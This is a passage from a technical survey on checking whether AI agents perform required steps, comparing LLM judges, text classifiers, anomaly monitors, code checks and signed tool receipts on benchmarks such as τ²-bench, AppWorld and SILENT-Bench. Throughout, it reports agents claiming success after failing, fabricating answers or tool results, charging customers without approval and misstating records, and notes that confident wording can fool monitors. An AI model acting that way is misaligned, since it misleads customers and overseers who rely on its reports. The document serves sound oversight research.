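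A read-only check is even harder to detect because it changes nothing in the database. The final state is the same whether or not the agent looked up a customer's membership or compared a dose with a limit. The tools enforce only some of the policy. For example, they reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the airline's booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, even though the policy sets the free allowance by membership and cabin class.

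The successor benchmark, τ²-bench, can check more. *SpeechGym* (2026), which reuses its scoring program, lists five yes-or-no components: the database, the required information, the required calls to tools that change data, the state of the customer's own device, and statements in ordinary language, such as that the agent confirmed the refund. Each task uses only some of these components, and its score is their product. Skipping a lookup therefore doesn't lower the agent's score unless the task includes a statement about it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that most τ-bench tasks leave checks of actions and communication out of the main reward.

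AppWorld, in which agents operate email, payment, music and shopping apps, has the same limitation because its tests also check changes in the apps' data.

### Correct results reached by breaking the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often τ-bench counts a run as a success despite a violation, which they call "corrupt success". They ran three agents four times on every task. GPT-5 then judged each run using the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript. A success counted as corrupt if GPT-5 found a fault in any of six areas: following the policy, describing the policy correctly, reporting data correctly, doing what the agent said it did, respecting the customer's wishes and answering the customer's questions.

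| Agent | Domain | Successes, as a share of runs | Corrupt, as a share of successes | Corrupt successes, as a share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 27% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 56% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 76% | 52% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 78% | 31% |

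Some of these violations are omissions in the sense used here. A Mistral agent told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69, and the customer agreed. The tool then charged $209, and the agent never asked the customer to approve that amount. In two Kimi runs, the system rejected the travel certificate the customer had chosen, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. All three runs ended with the expected database state and a reward of 1.

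Many other corrupt successes involve false statements. In one run, GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member. Her profile listed her as a regular member, but GPT-5 handed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called her Gold. A verifier that checks only for skipped actions would probably pass that run, because the agent did the lookup.

The 27% to 78% range is therefore too high as an estimate of skipped checks. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline domain and counted each type of error. In 50 of them, the agent's actions broke the policy, a category that includes skipped checks, forbidden changes and forbidden decisions. The three agents had about 296 airline successes combined, so about 17% had such a violation. An unknown share of these violations were skipped checks, and some missing confirmations may be in other categories.

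The manual review confirmed that 94% to 95% of the flagged runs were corrupt. In a separate random sample of 150 error findings, 89% were correct. These figures are positive predictive values, and sensitivity can't be estimated from the review because it covered only runs that the judge had flagged. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's airline figure from 27% to about 25%, while counting any violations that the judge missed would raise it.

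The review also found errors in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that was non-refundable under the policy. The agent correctly refused and offered to book a new flight, which the policy allows. The customer agreed, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The run earned a reward of 1 because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, it would have earned 0.

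### How often agents claim success after failing

Corrupt successes have a reward of 1, whereas Advani studied runs with a reward of 0 in which the agent still said the task was done. The airline, retail and telecom runs come from the public τ²-bench leaderboard and cover eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Advani reports false success as a share of failures. Someone who operates a verifier needs it as a share of all runs, which they can calculate from the published counts.

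| Source of runs | Runs | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 10% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 11% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| τ²-bench, all | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 3,510 | 1,879 with a status report | 1,425 | 76% | 41% |

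(Advani's text gives 48% for retail, slightly more than the counts imply.)

On AppWorld, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so the label does not depend on wording. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so their reports carried no information and Advani excluded them. The other two designs reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much older than those in the τ²-bench data, so the difference between 41% and 6% of runs is weak evidence of how the two benchmarks differ.

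In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also use tools, for example to see whether mobile data works on the phone. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain has the feature. Agents also failed less often in telecom, in 11% of runs compared with 22% in the other two domains. The lower failure rate accounts for a factor of two in the more than 25-fold difference in the share of runs with false claims.

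False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often concluded that an action must have worked instead of checking. These shares do not show which model misleads more customers, because that also depends on how often each model fails. On AppWorld, false successes fell from 88% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest, but they could still occur in a smaller share of runs on the easiest tasks if agents fail few of them.

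The "false success" label for τ²-bench can also include failed runs in which the agent's closing claim was true. A program searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases that claim completion, such as "has been processed", and for phrases that admit failure or hand the case over. If it found only the first kind, Advani counted the run as a false success. The program did not check whether the claimed action took place. An agent that cancelled the right flight but sent the refund to the wrong card would count as a false success if it closed with "your flight has been cancelled", which is true. Another 361 failures contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani left them out as ambiguous.

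### Judges and text classifiers on the same runs

Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 τ²-bench runs, split about equally among false successes, real successes and honest failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with its confidence in that verdict. Of the five prompts, one asked for a plain verdict, one left out the closing message, one added a checklist, one left out everything the agent wrote, and one told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

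The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. With about 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error is roughly 0.08, so the order of the judges means little. Three of the judges were also given the task's specification, including the expected actions, but this did not help, and Sonnet scored 0.63 with it.

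Advani attributes the poor results to confident language. On a success scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs that ended in a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that ended in an admission of failure. The gap shows that a failure is easier to recognise when the agent admits it, but it does not measure errors directly, because both groups of runs had failed.

The competing detectors count words and word pairs in the transcript, give more weight to the unusual ones, and pass the counts to a standard classifier trained on labelled runs. On tasks that were not in the training data, one with boosted decision trees had an AUROC of 0.83 and one with logistic regression had 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

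These scores depend on how closely the training data resembles the deployment data. When training and test runs could share tasks, the AUROC of the boosted trees rose to 0.94. When the classifiers were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain brought the AUROC of logistic regression back to 0.79–0.83.

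Some of the classifiers' advantage may come from how Advani chose the cases. Every false success contains a completion phrase and no refusal, because the program used those criteria to find them. The real successes did not have to meet these criteria, and many correct runs end in a refusal or a transfer. A classifier can therefore score better by detecting that an agent claimed success, even if it cannot tell whether the claim was true. Advani's controls reduce this concern but do not remove it. Leaving out the closing message lowered AUROC only from 0.932 to 0.924, but earlier messages may also reveal what the agent was about to claim. A comparison limited to runs in which the agent claimed success would show how much of the advantage comes from the selection.

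A small robustness test also suggests that wording matters. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, which made them false successes by the paper's definition. The classifier gave only 10 of them a probability of false success above one half. A monitor would have missed the other 40, although Advani counts the 10 changed verdicts as the sign of weakness.

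### The published comparison at equal base rates

Advani also estimates how many false successes a reviewer would find by reading only the most suspicious runs. When 10% of runs are flagged, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. Advani concludes that the classifier finds four to eight times as many for the same amount of review.

The two figures come from sets with different base rates. The base rate follows from the other numbers:

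Base rate = positive predictive value × flag rate / sensitivity

Half of the classifier's alarms were real, which implies that about 7% of runs were false successes (0.50 × 0.10 / 0.72). For the judge, 58% of alarms were real, and the same calculation gives about 45%. If 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes, even if all its alarms are real.

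Error rates allow a fairer comparison. The classifier caught far more false successes than the judge and wrongly flagged a smaller share of real successes, about 5% compared with 8%. At a 7% base rate, only about 11% of the judge's alarms would be real, down from 58%. The classifier's figure would be 50%, though it would vary by domain. With the same error rates, 64% of its alarms would be real in retail but only 5% in telecom, where false successes are rare.

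The AppWorld results are much weaker evidence about judges. A classifier that read only the sequence of API calls reached an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54. But all of these runs had failed, so neither number measures how well a monitor would separate failures from successes. The classifier learned to separate agents that reported success from agents that reported failure, which an operator could read directly from the status report. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no, so a judge could be right about every run and still have a low AUROC.

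### SILENT-Bench and agents that give up

Naagarajan and Streif built SILENT-Bench from τ-bench to study failures that produce no error message. As in τ-bench, whether a run succeeded depends on the final contents of the database. Most of the results come from 660 runs of an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 596 times.

To find the step at which each failed run went wrong, a program replays the run on a fresh copy of the database. After each of the agent's steps, it tests whether the reference actions could still produce the correct final state. The decisive step is the first one after which they no longer can. For example, an agent may make that state unreachable by canceling the wrong order.

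Only 66 of the 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In the others, the agent did nothing irreversible and stopped before finishing the task. Typically, it looked up the customer and transferred the conversation to a human without making the requested change to the reservation. Because replay finds no decisive step in these runs, the researchers assign one by convention, usually the hand-off or the last tool call. The share of failures with a verifiable step was 36% in the airline domain and 2% in retail. For GPT-4.1 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, it was 87%, so the share depends heavily on the agent and the tasks.

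Naagarajan and Streif call the runs without a decisive step "omissions", but these differ from skipped required actions. If the infusion agent handed a patient's case to a nurse before starting the pump, SILENT-Bench would count an omission because no dose was delivered, even though no dose check was due. If the agent skipped the check and delivered a dose that happened to be safe, SILENT-Bench would count a success. A detector that does well on this data may therefore be of little use to the ward for detecting skipped dose checks.

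The Mistral judge that gave nearly every run a failure score of 100 was no more useful when the researchers asked it for a yes-or-no verdict. It labeled 99% of the runs failures, when 90% were. The researchers gave it the transcript but not the task's specification or the database. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a correct run can end in the same transfer as a failed one.

The best single detector used the agent model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. At each step, the detector measures how many standard deviations the activations just before the agent acts are from their average over successful runs. The run's score is the largest of these deviations. The detector needs no labelled failures, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The detector's AUROC was 0.787, with a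 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.86.

### Length and position as baselines

Some of that performance requires no understanding of the run. Counting the agent's steps gave an AUROC of 0.72 and measuring transcript length gave 0.64, while a detector that compared the text with that of successful runs gave 0.55. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the activation score that length could predict, its AUROC fell to 0.68. The activations therefore carry some information beyond length, but less than the unadjusted AUROC suggests.

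In simulated conversations, a text detector's performance can also depend on which model plays the customer. In one pair of tests, the text detector's AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a local Qwen model did, while the activation detector scored about 0.8 in both. The exact values are uncertain because the tests contained only 21 and 13 successful runs, but a text detector tuned on simulated customers may not work as well on real ones.

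Position matters even more when a monitor must identify the step that went wrong. In failed runs by the 8-billion-parameter agent, a rule that always picks the last step, regardless of content, was correct in 96% of retail runs and 88% of airline runs, compared with 12% and 53% for the activation detector. The rule does better because the labelling convention puts most decisive steps at or near the end. On failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, its accuracy fell to near chance.

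For required actions, the equivalent baseline depends on when agents tend to skip checks. If most omissions on the ward happened in long runs at the end of a shift, a verifier could get a good AUROC from run length alone. It would then flag long runs with no missing checks and pass short runs with a missing check. Comparing the verifier's AUROC with that of run length would reveal this problem.

### Working back from precision to sensitivity

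As mentioned earlier, Naagarajan and Streif calculated that at a 10% false-alarm rate, 25% of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed. Rearranging Bayes' rule recovers the sensitivity behind these figures:

Sensitivity = [PPV / (1 − PPV)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × false-alarm rate

At a 5% base rate, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.10 imply a sensitivity of (0.25 / 0.75) × (0.95 / 0.05) × 0.10, or 0.63. At a 1% base rate, a PPV of 0.06 and the same false positive rate imply (0.06 / 0.94) × (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.10, again 0.63. The two PPVs therefore describe the same monitor at the same setting, with only the base rate changed. The result also agrees with the measured sensitivity of 0.632.

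That monitor is the combined one described earlier, which Naagarajan and Streif tested on 165 runs, not the activation detector with the AUROC of 0.787. The activations alone caught 56% of failures on those runs at the same false-alarm rate, so about 23% and 5% of alarms would be real. The same calculation is useful whenever a vendor reports precision at an assumed base rate but not sensitivity.

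### Why judges did better on inserted faults

Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge caught every fault of four inserted types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, did barely better than guessing on false successes. Model strength cannot explain this difference, so it must come from the tests.

Mohammadi's prompt listed the required steps, and the record showed whether each had happened. The SILENT-Bench judge did not know what the task required, and Advani's AppWorld judges saw at most an instruction and a list of API calls, without the replies. Missing evidence explains only part of the difference in results, since the task specification did not help the judges on τ²-bench. The benchmark runs were also harder to judge. An agent that claims success after a failure has usually missed its own mistake, which may be one wrong item or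 amount in a long conversation. A fault inserted into a six-step run is much easier to spot.

What counts as ground truth may matter as much, because the same verdicts can score well or badly depending on what they are compared with. Cao and colleagues' judge flagged 32 of GPT-5's roughly 120 airline successes, and human readers confirmed 30 of them as violations. If the benchmark's reward were the ground truth, all 32 would be false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 27%. The rate for Mistral-Large-3 would be 78%. Advani's judges assessed task completion instead, but a judge that marks a run down for a skipped confirmation would lose points in the same way.

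SILENT-Bench directly tested this effect. The Mistral judge named the labelled step in 41% of failed airline runs by the smaller agent. When instructed that the point of giving up counts as decisive, it named the labelled step in 85%. The judge had been able to read the runs but had been using a different definition of the decisive step. On runs by the larger, 70-billion-parameter agent, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 5% to 31%, so the definition was not the whole problem.

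Stronger judges might narrow the gap. The five judges Advani tested date from 2024 and 2025, and several of the agents they judged were newer. In Han and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected nearly all wrong actions, but those actions had been inserted. On agents' own errors, the GPT-5 judge in Cao and colleagues' study had a high positive predictive value. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for open models that reviewed individual steps in τ-bench retail and in a data-science benchmark. When the best judge flagged a step, human annotators agreed that it contained an error about 88% of the time, but accepted the judge's explanation only about 65% of the time. A judge that reports a skipped check may therefore flag the right step but give the wrong reason.

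These judges had the policy or the agent's instructions and looked for errors in the process rather than predicting a final state, so their task was closer to verifying required actions than Advani's test was. But neither study measured what its judges missed, because the annotators read only runs with at least one flagged error. Pisupati and colleagues chose this design to save effort, since each flagged run in τ-bench took about 20 minutes to read. At that speed, a reader would need 100 hours to check 300 unflagged runs, and finding no omissions in them would put the share of unflagged runs with a missed omission below 1%.

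## Code checks on tool records compared with model judges and anomaly detectors

A person may need 20 minutes to read a long run, but a program can test its tool records in a fraction of a second. First, someone has to turn the requirement into a condition that the record either meets or fails. For the infusion agent, a first version might be:

For every pump start, an earlier dose-limit call succeeded for the same patient, drug and dose.

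The program goes through the log in order. At each pump start, it collects the earlier dose-limit calls and discards those that concern another patient, drug or dose, returned an error, or finished too late. If none remain, it raises an alarm. Each of these criteria catches one kind of omission but can also flag a run in which nothing went wrong.

| Part of the condition | Omission it catches | Proper run it could flag |
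|---|---|---|
| a dose-limit call exists | the agent never called the tool | the agent used another approved tool |
| same patient and drug | the agent checked the patient in the next bed | two systems use different patient numbers |
| same dose | the agent checked yesterday's dose | one record uses milligrams, the other micrograms |
| the call succeeded | the agent ignored an error message | the log lost the status of a successful call |
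| the call finished before the pump started | the agent checked too late | the clocks of two machines disagree |

Before anyone relies on the check, the programmer can test that it raises alarms on the example runs in the middle column and passes those in the last.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, uses a fuller version to score agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. A run is correct if the agent called every required tool in any required order, the executed arguments match the request, the final state is right, and every value in the answer traces back to a correct tool result. When Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier, the error rate across seven agents rose from 52% to 75%. A rule that reacted only to failed calls missed the change because the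 altered calls ran normally.

The specification can be wrong. The benchmark stored a list of expected calls for each task, and in 360 of 945 tasks (38%) the list contradicted the request the agent received. Using those lists would have cut the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%. A program repeats such a mistake on every run, though a person might notice it in the first few.

### Records that the agent cannot write

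Agents sometimes report tool results they never obtained. Across the 13 agents Gurram tested, the share of runs where this happened ranged from 0% to 42.5%. This was largely because the test software accepted an action and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run before executing the action. The infusion agent's note claiming that it checked the dose is therefore weak evidence that it did.

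A database field can be just as weak as evidence when the agent fills it in itself. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a credit agent that must not set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can check the field with a simple lookup, but the result shows only what the agent claimed.

Basu (2026) describes a stronger kind of record in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. The software that runs the tools writes a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the language model does not have, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never ran. In the published format, the signature does not directly cover the number of results, so a verifier that uses this number should check it against the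 stored output.

To find an omission, a verifier looks for a receipt with the right tool and arguments. Because the receipt contains only a fingerprint of the input, the verifier needs either the original arguments or the exact format in which the software wrote them. The same dose in different units would produce a different fingerprint. A missing receipt is evidence of an omission only if the software writes one for every call and the verifier receives them all. A valid receipt shows that the tool ran, but the tool's data may have been wrong, and the agent may have ignored the result.

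Basu tested the system on 1,200 replies with inserted false claims about tool use and 600 without. It detected 91% of the false claims, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. At a 1% base rate, about 19% of its alarms would be real. Much of the difficulty is in matching sentences in the reply to receipts. A verifier of required actions can avoid that step by comparing the receipts with the list of required calls.

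### Requirements that code can and cannot settle

Rhodes calls a requirement "decidable" if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. A program can test whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is adequate. Many rules contain both kinds of condition. For example, a rule may require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline from two dates, but deciding what is material takes judgement. A program that treated any mention of a conflict as sufficient would pass disclosures that nobody had assessed.

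Someone has to decide which conditions code can check and which need judgement, and language models are unreliable at this. Rhodes asked four models to classify 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but on 73 conditions from a deployed credit agent's rules, all four tended to claim that code was enough. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the agent's conditions that need judgement, compared with 1% of such conditions in regulatory texts. All four models agreed that 41 of the agent's conditions were decidable by code, and 34 of those (83%) were, a modest gain over the 67% decidable in the whole set of 73. The sample is small, with only 24 conditions that need judgement, so the exact rates are uncertain.

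An LLM judge can match code when the requirement is explicit and the record is structured. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, two LLM verifiers agreed with a code verifier in all 97 calls on whether the agent had used an account tool before verifying the caller, and in all 20 cases on whether the agent had called a required tool. Some of the disagreements concerned speech. The code misread spoken postal codes and confused the number of instalments with the length of a loan. The LLM verifiers overlooked a clause, missed a pair of actions, and, in one type of error, gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence they had quoted.

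*OpenComputer* (2026) found a larger gap for agents that operate desktop software. A code verifier matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an LLM judge matched them on 95. However, the code could inspect the application's data and the judge worked from screenshots, so better evidence explains at least part of the gap.

Code can also flag acceptable behaviour that the programmer did not expect. A rule that demands one exact sequence of calls raises an alarm whenever the agent takes another valid route. Mohammadi found that such a rule flagged more than half of the real-agent runs that looser rules had passed. A model judge may accept the other route because it meets the same purpose. For code to accept it, the programmer must list the permitted routes or remove ordering conditions that the policy does not require.

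### Code checks and a statistical monitor on the same runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compares code checks directly with an anomaly detector. The study covers 2,823 runs across three agent frameworks, three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison uses a small part of these runs, including 63 healthy runs at the model's normal sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is).

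The anomaly detector, which Dubey calls a monitor, learns only from healthy runs. At each step it receives numbers that represent the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action, such as its duration and any error. It predicts the next step's numbers and adds up the prediction errors that are larger than usual. It raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold.

One code check recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received. Another, the coverage check, tests whether the agent made every call the task requires.

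| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The coverage check caught another 36% of all failures, each involving a required call the agent never made and the first check missed. This result is the closest in the study to the ward's problem.

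Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these same runs, so the 96% is optimistic. On 120 later runs with new tasks, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. The result also depends on the type of task. An agent that must collect and add figures will rarely reach the right total if it skips a call, so healthy runs will nearly always pass the coverage check. The infusion agent can skip a dose check and still deliver a safe dose, so an evaluator there would need labels for whether the agent performed the check.

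Dubey also collected 30 runs without inserted faults at a high temperature. Eleven failed, seven of them because the agent stopped without giving an answer. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or contained only a tool call caught all seven and flagged none of the other runs. The statistical monitors missed these stops and did no better than chance at ranking the failed runs as a group. Anomaly detectors may miss runs that end early because the steps before the stop can be normal.

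### Zero false alarms when omissions are rare

With no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5.7%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. This is slightly higher than the limit given by the one-sided rule of three. The later sample of 64 healthy runs gives almost the same limit.

Dubey also tested an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 labelled prompts and measured a sensitivity of 0.548 and a false-alarm rate of 0.052. Dubey had assumed rates of 0.90 and 0.02 when simulating a system that calls a judge only if the cheap monitor flags a case. The next table applies Bayes' rule to all these figures, treating them as rates for whole runs. The judge's rates come from different cases than the others, so small differences between methods mean little.

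| Method | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real at 1% | Alarms that are real at 20% | Passes that are failures at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both code checks, observed | 96% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.04% |
| Both code checks, upper limit | 96% | 5.7% | 15% | 81% | 0.04% |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 17.5% | 3% | 44% | 0.56% |
| Judge, assumed rates | 90% | 2% | 31% | 92% | 0.10% |
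| Judge, measured rates | 54.8% | 5.2% | 10% | 72% | 0.48% |

In 10,000 runs with 100 failures, the code checks would catch 96 failures and might raise anywhere from 0 to 564 false alarms. The range is this wide because the checks were tested on only 63 healthy runs. They would have to pass about 380 healthy runs without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that at least half of their alarms would be real at a 1% base rate.

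Another check in the study, which tests whether a tool's result has a form the tool can return, comes closer to that standard. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate is probably no higher than about 0.2%. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted context. If 1% of runs were corrupted this way and the rest were healthy, at least 70% of its alarms would be real. But the check detects only damaged results, so it would not find a skipped call.

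A programmer can also trace each of a code check's false alarms to its cause, which gives evidence about the check beyond the interval. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that looks for invalid shell commands before an agent runs them. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands with a 10.0% false-alarm rate. Every false alarm came from the part that compares a command's options with its help text, which is sometimes incomplete. The other parts check the syntax and whether the command's program exists. An operator could let the syntax and existence checks block commands and send alarms from the help-text check for review.

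The measured judge's alarms and passes are both much less reliable than the assumed judge's. At a 1% base rate, 10% of its alarms would be real instead of 31%, and the chance of a failure after a pass would be 0.48% instead of 0.10%. In Dubey's simulation, the combined system kept 82% of the detections made by a judge at every step when using the assumed rates, but only 43% when using the measured ones.

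The judge's average also understates how well it detects goal drift. It caught all 21 runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context, while the monitor caught every corrupted-context run in the same collection. A judge can understand that an agent is now answering a different question, but detecting a damaged tool result may only require comparing it with what the tool normally returns.

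### Thresholds that do not transfer

The code checks have no threshold. Dubey applied them unchanged to a Llama 3.1 agent with 8 billion parameters, and they caught all 110 failures. They raised no false alarms on its 10 healthy runs, but 10 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 31%.

The monitor did much worse when Dubey moved it between models. The developer sets its threshold using held-out healthy runs, so that with a false-alarm budget of 5%, for example, only 5% of those runs exceed it. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on a Qwen 2.5 agent and applied it to the Llama agent with matching tasks and tools, it flagged 75% of healthy runs. On the ward, that would mean about 7,400 false alarms in 10,000 runs at a 1% base rate.

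The AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, so a different threshold would not have fixed this. Recalibrating the monitor on the Llama agent's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The Llama agent's failures were therefore detectable, but the old model of normal behaviour did not fit that agent.

In a second test, Dubey applied the monitors to 1,882 runs of at least four steps from AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project. The main monitor still ranked failures above healthy runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at the 5% false-alarm budget it detected only 4.8% of failures, about the same share as flagging 5% of runs at random would detect.

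Both results can be true because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas the budget allows alarms only for the most extreme scores. Most failures in this collection ended within three steps of their first error, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. It caught 51% of the few that continued for at least nine more steps. In ATBench, another outside collection, the AUROC was only slightly higher at 0.779, but the monitor detected 31% of unsafe runs. An AUROC measured on one agent therefore poorly predicts how many failures a monitor will catch on another at a given false-alarm rate.

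Recalibration needs many healthy runs from the new agent. If the ward sets its threshold at the highest score among 60 healthy runs, it can be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 5%. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a 1% base rate, most alarms would still be false. The calibration runs must also match the conditions of use, although in Dubey's high-temperature tests the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs even after calibration at the same temperature.

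### Precision compared with the base error rate

A code check does not help much if it tests the wrong thing. Gurram studied a rule-based monitor that makes an agent withhold its answer after a second tool error or when the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor checks for signs of trouble, not whether the agent met a requirement.

The monitor's precision is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Gurram estimated it from a separate run of the same tasks without the monitor. On three open models, precision was between 0.30 and 0.45. Withholding answers at random would have been at least as precise, because these agents got 43% to 55% of all tasks wrong.

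An alarm's likelihood ratio is the odds of an error after the alarm divided by the odds before it. The ratio is below 1 if the flagged answers were wrong less often than the rest.

| Agent and source of labels | Base error rate | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, text matching | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, text matching | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Hermes 3 8B, text matching | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
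| GPT-4o-mini, text matching | 0.56 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, structured check | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.5 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the monitor appeared to reduce wrong answers from 56% of tasks to 33%. But it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 37%. Only about 4 points of the 23-point reduction came from choosing the right answers to withhold.

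Even that advantage depended on labels from a crude text match between the answer and a reference that usually only described the task. When Gurram scored the runs with the four structured conditions instead, 100 of the 186 withheld answers were wrong, compared with 130 expected if answers had been withheld at random. Some of this difference reflects variation between the monitored run and the separate one, but the result gives no reason to trust the alarms.

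With the original labels, the rule about repeated tool errors had a precision of 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini, well above the base error rate of 0.56. The rule about unfamiliar numbers had a precision of 0.24, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates. Comparing each rule's precision with the base error rate would have immediately shown that the second rule performed poorly.

Gurram's data also show how poorly judges can do without the right evidence. On 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the altered argument, the structured conditions measured a 22-point rise in errors, while a majority vote of three LLM judges measured a 2.5-point rise. The judges compared answers with task descriptions that contained no correct values, so they often could not tell that an answer was about the wrong city or patient.

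### Using code first and a judge for the rest

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, combine the two methods in a "Monitor Agent". They gave four agents tasks in which a tool failed or returned damaged data. Without oversight, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% of 2,100 runs and fabricated an answer in 17.3%, meaning that they presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In most of the other runs, they admitted failure.

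An early version of the Monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. That is a poor record for a gate, but the judge may still have done somewhat better than guessing. If those runs had the same mix of answers as the later baseline, only 28% of the correct and fabricated answers combined were fabricated, whereas 54% of the 85 vetoes of correct or wrong answers were justified.

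The researchers replaced that single question with a series of checks. Code searches the tool results for the answer's main values and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. If an answer contains no value to check, the Monitor prompts the agent to restate it. A language model then judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one posed. A veto sends the answer back for one revision, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would if the system discarded the answer.

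With the full Monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% of runs and fabricated ones fell to 10.8%. Without the final language-model judge, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%, so the judge caught some errors that the code checks missed. The full system also includes a language model that advises the agent after tool errors, and the comparison with no oversight does not separate the effect of this advice from that of the final checks.

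The Monitor still missed many errors caused by incomplete data. In one run, a tool returned half the rows in a file and the agent reported their total, 32,000, instead of the correct 48,750. Recalculating the total from the same rows gives the same wrong number. Across faults of this type, the full Monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the final language-model check did not reduce it. The recalculation rule also rejected some correct answers because it misread tasks that asked for a converted total. On the ward, a code check would likewise pass a dose comparison based on an incomplete patient record, because the tool call took place.

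False alarms were less harmful in Dubey's study too, where an alarm led to a repair attempt. The system returned each flagged run to its last fact-gathering step and told the agent which check had failed. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again, and spoiled no correct runs because the checks had flagged none.

### Extracting requirements from prompts

All of these checks need a list of requirements, but many organisations have only a long prompt in ordinary language. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn such prompts into rules. It extracts required and forbidden sequences of actions, limits on the arguments of tool calls, and rules about the agent's messages. It also predicts a plan for the task. For policy rules, AgentPex instructs the model to include only what the text explicitly states.

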